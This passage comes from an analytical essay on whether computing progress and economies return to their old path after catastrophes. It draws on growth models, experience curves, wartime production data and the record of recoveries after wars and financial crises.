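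*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) proposed what economists now call semi-endogenous growth, in which φ is below 1. Research drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers can rise, and so ultimately on population growth. If the number of researchers, L, grows at a rate n, knowledge eventually grows at λn/(1 − φ) a year.

In this model, survivors recover lost knowledge. They again face easier problems than those at the old frontier, so they advance faster than normal. The recovery can be calculated exactly from an equation that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out for AI research, in which W raised to the power 1 − φ equals its starting value plus a running total of research done since. A disaster subtracts a fixed amount from this total. The total grows at a rate λn, so the missing share halves every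 ln 2/(λn) years, or about every 17 years with λ = 1 and n = 4 per cent.

The 4 per cent figure comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which puts annual growth in research effort between 1930 and 2015 at 4.3 per cent and rounds it down. The paper also sets λ at three quarters, which would lengthen the half-life to 23 years.

The early part of the recovery is faster when φ is lower. Suppose half of W is lost. If φ is −2, knowledge at first grows eight times as fast as normal, and after 17 years it is 17 per cent below the old path. If φ is 0.8, knowledge at first grows only about 15 per cent faster than normal, and after 17 years it is 28 per cent below the old path.

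Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculated how long a growth rate takes to move halfway back to its long-run value. Starting from 2 per cent, with a long-run rate of 1 per cent, it takes 14 years using an estimate of φ for the whole American economy and 203 years using one for semiconductors. The 203-year figure depends on the long-run rate of 1 per cent, which, with φ at 0.8, implies that research effort grows by only 0.2 per cent a year. The number of transistors on a chip actually grew by about 35 per cent a year, which implies that research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year. At that pace, computing would recover half of a small loss in ten years.

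Losing researchers instead delays knowledge permanently. If L halves and then grows at its old rate n, it stays ln 2/n years behind its old path, or 17 years when n is 4 per cent. Knowledge eventually falls behind by the same amount. The delay is the same for any φ, but the shortfall in knowledge is larger when φ is higher. With λ = 1, knowledge ends up 21 per cent below its old path if φ is −2. If φ is 0.8, it ends up at one thirty-second of its old path, because knowledge on that path doubles five times in 17 years.

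The delay would be longer if the number of researchers could grow only as fast as the population. At 1 per cent a year, recovering from the loss of half of them would take 69 years. The survivors could speed this up by putting a larger share of people into research. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950, and attributes the rest to changes such as better education and a rising share of people in research. That share is still small, so in principle a smaller population could restore the old number of researchers and return to the old path. But a society struggling to feed itself would probably move people out of research.

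Catastrophes are also more likely to reduce L than W. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so one readable copy of a design may be enough to preserve it, whereas every engineer who dies reduces L. In this model, losing half of all researchers would do more lasting harm than losing half of all knowledge.

The equation applies to the world as a whole and predicts any one country's growth poorly, because ideas cross borders. Jones notes that growth in Luxembourg and Singapore does not depend only on ideas from their own researchers.

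### When knowledge feeds on itself

If φ is above 1, growth accelerates even with a constant number of researchers. With φ = 2 and the constants combined into k, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW². Its solution is W = 1/(k(T − t)), which becomes infinite at time T. The time remaining is 1/(kW), so halving W doubles the time remaining. A world 20 years from infinite growth would be 40 years away after losing half its knowledge, and 200 years away after losing 90 per cent.

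Kurzweil considers this equation in his appendix and doubts it, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. Sandberg regards the infinity as a sign that the model stops applying at some point, but thinks such a model could still describe growth before that point. He cites work by the economist Michael Kremer in which larger populations invent more and inventions support larger populations, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. World population fitted a curve of this kind until about 1970. In such a model, a plague that halved the population in the distant past would have delayed all later growth by centuries or more.

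The table gives the main cases, using the numbers from the examples above. In the rows with φ below 1, λ is 1 and n is 4 per cent.

| Model | Shock | W compared with the old path | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1, constant L (Kurzweil's first model) | Half of W lost | Stays at half | One year, permanently |
| Kurzweil's second model | Half of W lost, N on its old path | Stays at half | One year, shrinking towards zero |
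| Kurzweil's second model | N halved, then grows at its old rate | Falls ever further behind | Rises towards 20 years |
| φ below 1, growing L | Half of W lost, L on its old path | Returns, with a half-life of about 17 years | Shrinks towards zero |
| φ below 1, growing L | L halved, then grows at its old rate | Settles at a fixed fraction | Rises towards 17 years |
| φ = 2, constant L | Half of W lost, 20 years before infinite growth | Falls ever further behind | 20 years, permanently |

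The delay disappears only if spending or the number of researchers stays on its old path or returns to it. If L is constant, every loss of W puts the world back where it was at an earlier date.

### Destroyed machines

These equations leave out factories and equipment, which a war is more likely to destroy than knowledge. The economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model includes them. Output is Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α), where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is now the whole workforce, and A is technology. Economists often put α at about one third. In the model, people invest a fixed share of output, a fixed share of capital wears out each year, and technology improves at a constant rate whatever else happens.

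If a war destroys half the capital, output falls by about 21 per cent. Investment also falls by 21 per cent, but only half as much capital wears out, so the stock grows proportionally faster than usual. The ratio of capital to output returns to normal at a rate of (1 − α)(n + g + δ) a year, where n is now the growth rate of the workforce, g that of technology and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. If n, g and δ are 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the gap halves every 13 years, and output eventually rejoins its old path.

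In Solow's model, technology (A) never catches up with its old path after a loss, because it keeps growing at the same rate (g) from a lower level. If g is 2 per cent a year, halving A delays technology permanently by 35 years. When a shock destroys machines but not knowledge, the model predicts that the economy rebounds to its old path.

Solow's model supports Kurzweil's remark about recessions better than his own equations do. A depression leaves machines idle and people out of work, but most of the knowledge survives, so the model predicts faster growth afterwards. Checking whether economies have in fact returned to their old growth paths requires national accounts data. The prediction is less certain for chip factories, where much of the knowledge may lie in the equipment and in the habits of the staff who run it.

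### A minimum scale

In all these models, growth can resume from any level above zero. Kurzweil's first equation implies that a society left with a billionth of its knowledge about computers would regain its former level in thirty years. That is hard to believe, because a fragment of a chip design is useless without the rest, and a factory that makes specialised parts has to close if it cannot sell enough to cover its fixed costs.

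*Technological progress and regress in pre-industrial times* (Aiyar, Dalgaard and Moav, 2008) offers a model of why some societies lost skills they once had. Standard growth models cannot explain this because they treat knowledge as a stock that never shrinks. In this model, every technique has a fixed cost. When the population falls, so does demand, and some techniques become unprofitable. People stop using them and do not teach them to the next generation. The population can then regrow only to the size that the remaining techniques will support, until people slowly rediscover the old techniques or find new ones.

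In their equations, the number of techniques that an economy can support rises with population raised to a power below one third. If an epidemic halves the population and leaves the land unharmed, at most about a fifth of the techniques become unprofitable. The model has only one stable long-run state, so the economy eventually recovers in full. The model therefore explains a long regression but not a permanent end to progress.

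Aiyar and colleagues accept that their mechanism is weaker today, because books and computers can store technical knowledge that once existed only in people's heads. People can take up a recorded technique again when demand returns. But the fixed costs remain, so the survivors might understand a technology and still be too few to use it.

A point of no return requires a further assumption, such as that knowledge decays unless people keep renewing it. In an example with invented numbers, φ and λ are both 1, research adds 4 per cent to knowledge each year and 1 per cent decays, so knowledge normally grows by 3 per cent a year. If 70 per cent of researchers die and nobody replaces them, knowledge still grows by 0.2 per cent a year. If 80 per cent die, it shrinks by 0.2 per cent a year and goes on shrinking. With φ below 1, knowledge would stop declining at some lower level, because relearning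 gets easier as people forget more.

A shock the size of the Second World War would give little warning of this threshold, because in the example, losing 3 per cent of researchers would reduce growth only from 3 per cent to 2.88 per cent.

### What is the value of φ?

Researchers estimate φ by comparing a technology's growth with the effort that went into it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The growth rate of transistor density stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose, as the equation predicts if φ is below 1.

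Assuming that λ is 1, Jones estimates from findings of this kind that φ is about 0.8 for Moore's law, −2 for the American economy as a whole, and between −5 and −6 for corn and soybean yields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses values equivalent to a φ of −1.4 for the economy. By these estimates, computing is unusual in how slowly its ideas have become harder to find, but even there φ is below 1.

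The main alternative is a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, in which φ is exactly 1. Romer saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were diminishing. If φ is 1, lost knowledge causes a permanent delay, and halving the number of researchers halves the growth rate for as long as their number stays down. In a second 1995 paper, Jones objected that the number of scientists and engineers had grown exponentially without any matching rise in economic growth. Some economists replied that φ could still be 1 within each line of products, because the extra researchers had spread out over more lines. The 2020 results are evidence against this reply, because they show research productivity declining within particular products too.

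The newest challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026). The researchers matched patents to records for all private American firms with employees and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. A 1 per cent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent more at the end. The relationship between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The researchers suggest that other forces, such as regulation or changes in competition, may be holding growth down.

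How far this undermines the low estimates depends on what a patent measures. If each patent adds a fixed amount to knowledge, the equation predicts that patents per researcher will rise over time whenever φ is above 0. A rise would then contradict the estimate of −2 for the economy but fit the estimate of 0.8 for Moore's law quite well. If each patent instead improves technology by a fixed percentage, the finding is evidence against any φ below 1. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, so a φ somewhat below 1 still seems the best guess for computing.

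AI could change the answer by doing research itself, because L would then rise with W. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model growth that keeps accelerating on its own if a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology speeds up the discovery of new technology by more than 1 per cent, counting all the feedback through AI. They calculate that, for this to happen, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9 per cent, and think it is increasing. If the gain passed the threshold, the effects of a shock would be closer to those in the φ = 2 case, where losing knowledge delays progress for much longer.

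*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, acceleration requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, though the paper describes the evidence that it does as imperfect and mixed. If they cannot, φ alone must exceed 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that existing estimates of the returns to AI research come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they are probably too high for a world where it is fixed or growing slowly. A catastrophe that shut down chip factories would create those conditions.

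## Does progress come with time, or with production and research effort?

A catastrophe that closed the world's chip factories could leave most chip designs intact. The damage to progress would depend on why chips get cheaper. If the main reason is discoveries made outside the factory, the cost of making a chip could keep falling while the factories were closed, and they would reopen with better technology. If engineers learn mostly from the chips they make, progress would stop along with production.

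Each view has its own forecasting rule. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year:

C = C₀e^(−μt)

Here C is the cost of one unit, t is time and μ is the rate of decline. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

C = C₀Z^(−b)

Z is cumulative production, and b measures how strongly cost responds to it. Theodore Wright proposed this rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes.

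### A disaster that cuts output by nine tenths

Suppose that cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production (so b is about 0.32) and that output grows by 40 per cent a year. Cumulative production then also grows by 40 per cent a year, so it doubles every 2.1 years and cost falls by about 10 per cent a year.

Now suppose a disaster cuts output to a tenth of its old path, after which it grows by 40 per cent a year again. If cumulative production is 1 at the time of the disaster, then t years later it is

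Z = 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.4^t

On the old path, cumulative production would have been 1.4^t. The next doubling comes when 1.4^t reaches 11, which takes 7.1 years instead of 2.1. Eventually the 0.9 term becomes negligible, and cumulative production is a tenth of what it would have been. Output growing at 40 per cent a year takes 6.8 years to increase tenfold, so the delay approaches 6.8 years, and in any given year the product costs about twice as much as it would have on the old path.

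The table gives the cost of one unit, starting from 100 at the time of the disaster.

| Rule and course of output | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, whatever happens to output | 58 | 34 | 11 |
| Wright's law, output returns to its old path after five years | 89 | 35 | 11 |
| Wright's law, output stays at a tenth of its old path | 89 | 65 | 24 |

Under Wright's law, technology can therefore return to its earlier trend after a catastrophe, but only if output returns to its old path. The production lost in five bad years then soon becomes small compared with everything made since.

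The length of the delay depends on how far output falls and how fast it regrows. The learning rate doesn't affect the delay, only how much more people pay during it. If output fell by half instead of nine tenths, the delay would be about two years. If production stopped completely, cost would stay where it was until production resumed.

### Why ordinary records cannot separate the two rules

If cumulative production Z grows at a steady rate r, then Z is proportional to e^(rt), and Wright's law becomes C = C₀e^(−brt), which is Moore's law with μ = br. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two rules are indistinguishable under this condition. Most technologies seem to meet it.

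Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six rules for forecasting costs, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer. For each technology, they fitted the rules to the data up to a past date and compared the forecasts with later costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

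A rule based only on annual output, which would reflect economies of scale, did worse than the others over short periods. This suggests that past production matters as well as current volume. But cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and Nagy and colleagues noted that they had too few exceptions to choose between Moore's law and Wright's law. They also had hardly any examples of a large fall in annual output. The similar performance of the two laws is therefore not evidence that costs would keep falling if factories shut.

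The two rules can agree closely, as they do for transistors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) lists 38 years of data in which the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 per cent a year and cumulative production rose by about 79 per cent a year. Those rates imply a b of 0.86, and a direct estimate from the yearly changes gives 0.85. Under Wright's law, a lasting tenfold cut in output would delay such a fast-growing industry by only four years, but its transistors would cost seven times as much as they would have without the cut.

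Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when annual output is uneven, because each year's output is added to everything made before. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula which implies that when output grows by 40 per cent a year, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about 40 per cent as much as the growth of output. They also tested Wright's law using the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this advantage, its forecasts were only slightly better than those of Moore's law across their 51 technologies.

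### Do costs return to their trend?

Versions of Moore's law differ on whether costs return to the old trend after a bad year or progress is delayed. In one version, costs scatter around a fixed trend line. A bad year puts the cost above the line but doesn't make the next year's cost any more likely to be high, so the shock has no lasting effect. Kurzweil treats the scatter of machines around his fitted curve in this way.

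In the other version, each year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up:

log C this year = log C last year − μ + shock

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks add up, and the cost does not tend to return to its earlier course. If a shock raises the price of solar panels by half, and the price normally falls by 10 per cent a year, it will reach every later level about four years late. The same shock would delay transistor prices by less than a year, because they normally fall faster.

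*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) applied the random walk to 53 technologies that had clearly become cheaper. On average, the random walk forecast costs more accurately than a fixed line, especially over short periods. This is evidence against snap-back in the cost of individual technologies, but it is weak because many of the records have only 15 or 20 points, too few for the usual statistical tests of whether shocks last. The shocks were also mostly ordinary price movements, and the model assumes that the old rate of improvement always resumes.

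The random walk also shows how uncertain long forecasts should be. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend. When the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, as in most of Farmer and Lafond's tests, the typical error is five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. Kurzweil's 1981 projection was much more accurate than these figures would lead us to expect, though he had a far longer record to work from.

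Time alone cannot make things cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not reliably improved. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much when they wrote as it had in 1890. In a forecasting rule, time is a proxy for other causes of falling costs, such as research, better tools from other industries and more efficient markets. Costs would therefore keep falling as Moore's law predicts after a catastrophe only if those processes continued.

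### American war production

Separating the effect of time from that of production requires an industry whose output did not grow steadily, and a way to account for reverse causation, because falling prices raise sales. Suppose that outside discoveries lower a product's cost and price by 10 per cent a year, that demand would grow by 30 per cent a year at a constant price, and that halving the price doubles sales. Output then grows by 44 per cent a year, and cost falls by 18 per cent with every doubling of cumulative production, even though nobody has learned anything from making the product. Nordhaus made this criticism of Wright's law in 2014.

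The Second World War provides a way around both problems. American factories made about two thirds of all the military equipment that the two sides produced. Generals ordered what they needed at the front, so prices had little influence on demand. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and fell, which no steady trend in time could match. In a working paper, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used these changes to estimate the equation

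change in log C = α + β × change in log Z

The term α is the monthly change in cost that would occur without further experience, and β is the effect of experience. They estimated both for three datasets.

| Data | Average monthly fall | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
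| Unit costs of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving time out of the equation for labour hours gave a fall of about 20 per cent per doubling in one version of the analysis, the same figure Wright had found before the war. Including time lowered the estimate, as it should if other improvements were also happening. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

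The estimates from contract prices are the least secure. The effect of experience is not statistically significant once the equation includes time, and it disappears if each branch has its own time trend. For unit costs, the researchers had only two observations per product. They also had to use rough figures for broad categories, such as aircraft, to estimate how many units of each product American factories had made before the war. They judged, however, that no plausible estimate would raise the share due to time above about 70 per cent. They could not measure research spending on each product, so the estimated effects of time and experience probably both include some of the effect of research.

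Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. By the following spring it was making far fewer, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Economies of scale could not explain this, because output had dropped, and Lafond and colleagues found little effect of monthly output in any of their data. The cause could be experience, which grew with every car made, or outside improvements.

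The economist Kazuhiro Mishina found the opposite at Boeing's Seattle factory, where productivity in making the B-17 bomber stopped improving when the company cut production. If that were the usual pattern, a factory running at a tenth of its old output would make no progress until its orders recovered. The larger data set suggests that Boeing's experience was unusual, but the difference between the two factories is a reason not to expect every industry to respond alike.

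If half the normal fall in cost comes from time and half from experience, the damage in the earlier example falls by about half. If output stays at a tenth of its old path, a unit costs 47 in year 10, compared with 34 under Moore's law and 65 under Wright's. The delay approaches 3.4 years.

This estimate could be far too low for a global catastrophe. The part of the improvement due to time was estimated from a country whose economy was booming and whose government was rapidly increasing its spending on research. Factories there could draw on advances in other industries because those industries were also busy. A disaster that damaged most industries at once would reduce both parts of the improvement, but the calculation assumes it would reduce only the part due to experience.

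### Organisational forgetting

Wright's law assumes that nobody loses what they have learned. In practice, workers leave, teams break up and people lose skills they do not use. Economists call the loss of a firm's production knowledge organisational forgetting.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, a fifth of accumulated experience disappears each year (an invented figure) and the original 20 per cent learning rate applies to what remains. After output drops by nine tenths, factories lose experience faster than they gain it. Cost rises by about 10 per cent over three years and takes six years to return to its starting level. The long-run delay is still 6.8 years, because by then almost all the remaining experience is recent. A complete stop in production would be much worse. After ten years, only about a tenth of the experience would remain, and the first new units would cost twice as much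 as the last ones made before the disaster.

Whether firms forget anything like this fast is disputed. An influential study of Lockheed airliners found that forgetting was important. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes a reply by the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. They compared production costs for that company's MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011 before and after strikes. Costs rose slightly around each strike and quickly returned to normal.

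They then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of airliners grounded for maintenance, since airlines may ask the manufacturer to take replacement parts from unfinished planes. These disruptions explained most of what earlier researchers had attributed to forgetting. The war data also suggest that forgetting had little effect, because allowing for it improved the fit only a little.

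However, the strikes were a mild test because supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the production line, so people who knew the work kept doing it. The results show that a firm can keep its knowledge through a short stoppage when its managers stay and its suppliers survive. A catastrophe that closed factories for ten years, or killed many of the people who ran them, would remove the conditions that made recovery easy.

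### Research effort and the industry's plan

Neither rule includes the number of people trying to improve a technology. The number of researchers needed to sustain Moore's law has risen more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s, which suggests that this number has been essential. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8 per cent a year. Keeping up the pace therefore requires about 7 per cent more research effort every year.

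A disaster could slow this kind of progress without killing any researchers if it stopped the research workforce from growing, because each improvement would still make the next one harder to find. Using the estimate of 0.8 for φ in Moore's law, the time needed to double the number of transistors on a chip would rise from two years to about 3.4 years after a decade without workforce growth. Chips would then have less than half as many transistors as they would have had without the disaster, and the gap would keep widening. Neither the random walk nor the example of falling output allows for such a slowdown.

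Production also affects research effort, because chip makers pay for much of their research and their new factories out of sales. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, the cost rises tenfold in about 13 years. An industry that lost nine tenths of its sales might be able to afford only the kind of factory it was building 13 years earlier, unless governments or other investors made up the difference. Existing factories could still make current chips, but the next generation of chips would be delayed.

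The same paper notes that the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development. The trend may therefore have been partly self-fulfilling. If suppliers and chip makers all expect a new generation of chips in two years, each has a reason to finish its own work by then. A catastrophe could break up that arrangement even where factories and engineers survived.

Kurzweil's account of computing answers this objection. Price-performance was already improving in relay machines and vacuum-tube computers, before a chip industry existed to plan it, so planning cannot have started the trend. Results for other technologies support him. Beer, for example, also became cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, though much more slowly, and brewers presumably had no shared timetable.

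But planning could still have made progress faster or steadier. Nordhaus found that improvement was slow before the 1940s, which is consistent with planning having sped it up afterwards, although electronics is a more obvious explanation.

The trend could extend beyond one industry's plan and still depend on production. Manufacturers made far more calculating machines in the 1910s than in the decade before, and the later industries also expanded. Each of Kurzweil's five methods of computing improved while markets grew and more people worked on the problem. His second equation includes this growth as rising resources for computing, so by his reasoning the trend could still falter without continued funding and engineers, even after outlasting four technologies.

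## Do economies return to their old path after wars and crises?

Companies and governments pay for research and new factories out of what the economy produces, so a lasting loss of output would also hold back computing. Countries have typically regained about half of the output they lost in wars and depressions, and little or nothing after financial crises. This is evidence against Kurzweil's claim, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, that economies return after every slump to where they would have been without it. But a few places recovered from terrible destruction, and much depends on what a place has left to rebuild with.

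### Trends and unit roots

Suppose that output normally grows by 2 per cent a year and a slump leaves it 10 per cent below its trend. In a simple model, the gap then changes according to

gap this year = ρ × gap last year + new shock

If ρ (rho) is 0.8, a fifth of the gap closes each year, and after ten years output is only about 1 per cent below its trend, which is a snap-back. If ρ is exactly 1, the gap never closes, and the slump causes a delay of about five years. Statisticians say that a series with ρ equal to 1 has a unit root. The simplest example is the random walk with drift that Farmer and Lafond applied to the costs of technologies. In more general models with a unit root, part of a shock fades and part of it lasts, so finding a unit root does not show how much of a slump is permanent.

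Until the early 1980s, most economists treated recessions as temporary departures from a slowly moving trend. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested 14 American series and could not rule out a unit root in most of them. If those series do have unit roots, a typical recession permanently shifts the economy's course.

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, replied that a trend with a single break could produce the same result. If output grows steadily, drops once and then grows steadily from the lower level, a test that assumes an unbroken trend will wrongly indicate that every shock lasts. Perron allowed for a fall in level at the 1929 crash in Nelson and Plosser's data, and for a change in slope after 1973 in a postwar series of quarterly output. With those breaks, he rejected the unit root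 for most of the series.

This supports Kurzweil on ordinary recessions but counts against his main example, the Depression. Perron concluded that the only shocks with lasting effects were the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil price shock. In Perron's analysis, the economy keeps to a steady trend only because he lets the Depression lower that trend permanently.

Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron chose the dates of the two breaks knowing what had happened. An analyst who can put a break wherever the data bend most will find it easier to fit a steady trend around it. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, found that for many of the series the tests could not distinguish the two models, even though their predictions after a shock differ greatly. With ρ at 0.95, a gap takes more than 13 years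 to halve, and a century of data from one country contains too few large slumps to distinguish such a slow recovery from a gap that never closes.

### Why the American record looks so steady

American output per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century. It fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but by about 1942 it had returned to its pre-1929 trend. On a logarithmic chart, the Depression appears as a temporary dip, so Kurzweil's description of it as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth seems fair.

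This evidence is weaker than it looks because output caught up while the government was ordering weapons on an enormous scale. We can't tell whether the economy would have rejoined the line by itself. Technology may also have advanced unusually fast in those years. If so, the Depression could have done lasting harm even though output returned to the old line, because without the Depression output would have risen above it.

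A respectable theory supports Kurzweil's view. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* (Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, 2023) describes Milton Friedman's "plucking" model, in which output is like a string glued lightly to the underside of a board. Shocks pluck the string downward at random points, and it springs back to the board. The model fits Friedman's observation that the depth of a recession helps predict the strength of the recovery, but the length of an expansion does not help predict the next recession. However, the model does not rule out that the board, which represents the path output returns to, could sit lower or slope less steeply after a crisis.

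The United States may also have been lucky. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) studied large falls in consumer spending in 24 countries, with records starting between 1890 and 1914, and identified no American disaster after the Depression. By its estimates, a randomly chosen country has a 12 per cent chance of going 72 years without a disaster, and there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one country in 24 will go about that long. Chance alone could therefore explain the American calm, and a forecaster who studies only the United States is studying one of the luckier countries.

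### How much do countries lose for good?

Nakamura and colleagues' model allows a disaster to have both temporary and permanent effects, so they don't have to choose between a fixed trend and a unit root. They split consumer spending into a potential level, a temporary gap and ordinary noise. A disaster can open a gap that later closes, and can also change the potential level to which spending returns. Their starting assumptions treated a long-run gain as just as likely as a long-run loss, so the loss they found comes from the data.

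They estimated that each year of a disaster lowers spending by about 11 per cent temporarily and 2.5 per cent permanently. Disasters last about six years on average. Across the 53 they identified, spending fell to 29 per cent below where normal growth would have taken it, and remained 14 per cent below permanently. If spending normally grows by 2 per cent a year, a permanent loss of 14 per cent is equivalent to a delay of seven to eight years.

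Permanent losses varied widely around this average. France's loss from the Second World War was only about 7 per cent, which was typical of many European countries. South Korea's was 48 per cent, though the model treats the whole period from 1940 to 1960 there, including the Korean War, as a single disaster. For the American Depression, the estimates are a 26 per cent fall and a 14 per cent permanent loss.

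That last figure conflicts with the picture of American output returning to its old path by 1942. This may be partly because the study measures household spending, which wartime production did little to raise. The model also lets each country's trend growth change in 1946 and again in 1973, so it counts faster growth after the war as a new trend rather than as recovery. Both choices are defensible, but the size of a "permanent" loss depends heavily on where one draws the old path.

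The sample probably makes disasters look milder than they were. Nakamura and colleagues used only countries with unbroken annual records since before the First World War, and a country that stops keeping records for some years has probably suffered badly. Russia and China are missing, though both went through wars and revolutions at least as destructive as most of those in the data.

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, studied more countries over a quieter period, 190 of them between 1960 and 2001. They found no significant rebound in output after financial crises and a partial one after civil wars. A comment on the study, also titled *Growth Dynamics*, showed that they had miscoded the civil wars. With correct coding, the average civil war reduced output by 18 per cent, more than any other kind of crisis they had studied.

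A different objection applies to the result for financial crises, which often end a boom. Cerra and Saxena themselves found that growth forecasts made before crises were too optimistic. A trend line drawn through the boom years will be too steep, so output can seem to fall permanently short of a level it would not have reached even without the crisis. This could account for some of the measured loss. It is less of a problem for wars, which don't usually begin because an economy has overheated.

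Cerra and Saxena later extended their claim to every kind of recession. They write, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, that even recessions caused by external shocks or small policy mistakes lead to permanent losses. If they are right, Kurzweil is wrong about the mild cases as well as the severe ones. But the tests that left the American debate unresolved are also too weak to settle the question for mild recessions. The case for lasting damage is much stronger for large disasters.

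### After 2008 and after COVID-19

The financial crisis of 2008 did more than any statistical test to revive interest in lasting economic damage. American output had grown by about 3 per cent a year over the previous two decades. From 2007 to 2019 it grew by less than 2 per cent a year, leaving it more than a tenth below the level the old rate would have produced. Cerra and colleagues report that output in the advanced economies also stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade.

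Economists call this dependence on past shocks hysteresis, and Cerra and colleagues review several ways it could arise. Unemployed workers miss experience that would have made them more productive. Firms cut research when sales fall, and they learn less from production because they produce less. In models with these features, even a temporary loss of demand lowers output permanently. In other models, a slump can raise output above its old path by closing the least efficient firms or freeing people to work on research.

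It is unclear how much of the American shortfall the crisis caused. The population was ageing, so the workforce would have grown more slowly anyway, and productivity growth had begun to weaken a few years before the crash. The Equitable Growth piece concludes that the lasting damage was much smaller than its writer had feared but much bigger than zero, which seems about right. The economy did not have the burst of unusually fast growth needed to return to its old path, and after ten years of expansion output was no closer to it.

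The United States economy returned to its earlier path after the COVID-19 pandemic. Output fell faster in the spring of 2020 than in any other quarter on record, but it had passed its earlier peak by 2021. At the end of 2024 it was about 12 per cent higher than five years before, slightly more than official forecasters had expected before the pandemic. In the euro area, output grew only about 5 per cent over the same five years, well short of the earlier trend, partly because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

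COVID-19 is therefore one fairly good example, in Kurzweil's favour, of economies returning to their old path. But the pandemic did unusually little damage to productive capacity. It killed well under 1 per cent of the world's people and destroyed no factories. Governments in rich countries replaced much of the lost income, so most firms and households could resume what they had been doing before.

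### Germany, Japan and the bombed cities

By the end of the Second World War, output per person in both West Germany and Japan had fallen to around half its peak or less. Both countries passed their prewar levels during the 1950s and kept growing until 1973, by about 5 per cent a year per person in West Germany and 8 per cent in Japan. By then, Japan's output per person was far above any reasonable extrapolation of its prewar growth.

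A return to its old path can't explain why Japan's economy grew so far beyond it. Before the war, Japan had been much poorer than the United States, and afterwards its firms adopted methods that American firms already used. Nakamura and colleagues' model also separates this growth from recovery by treating the boom after the war as a change in trend, which is why they describe large permanent losses as typical of the Asian countries in their sample, including Japan. On this accounting, the war set Japan back a long way and Japan then grew for other reasons. But if the defeat brought about the reforms behind the boom, some of that growth should be attributed to the war.

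The recovery of Japan's cities after the Second World War is the best measured. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein followed 303 of these cities from 1925 to 1965. American bombing of 66 of them destroyed almost half of all buildings and two thirds of productive capacity, killed 300,000 people and left 40 per cent of the inhabitants homeless. Most of the other cities were practically untouched, so Davis and Weinstein could compare the two groups.

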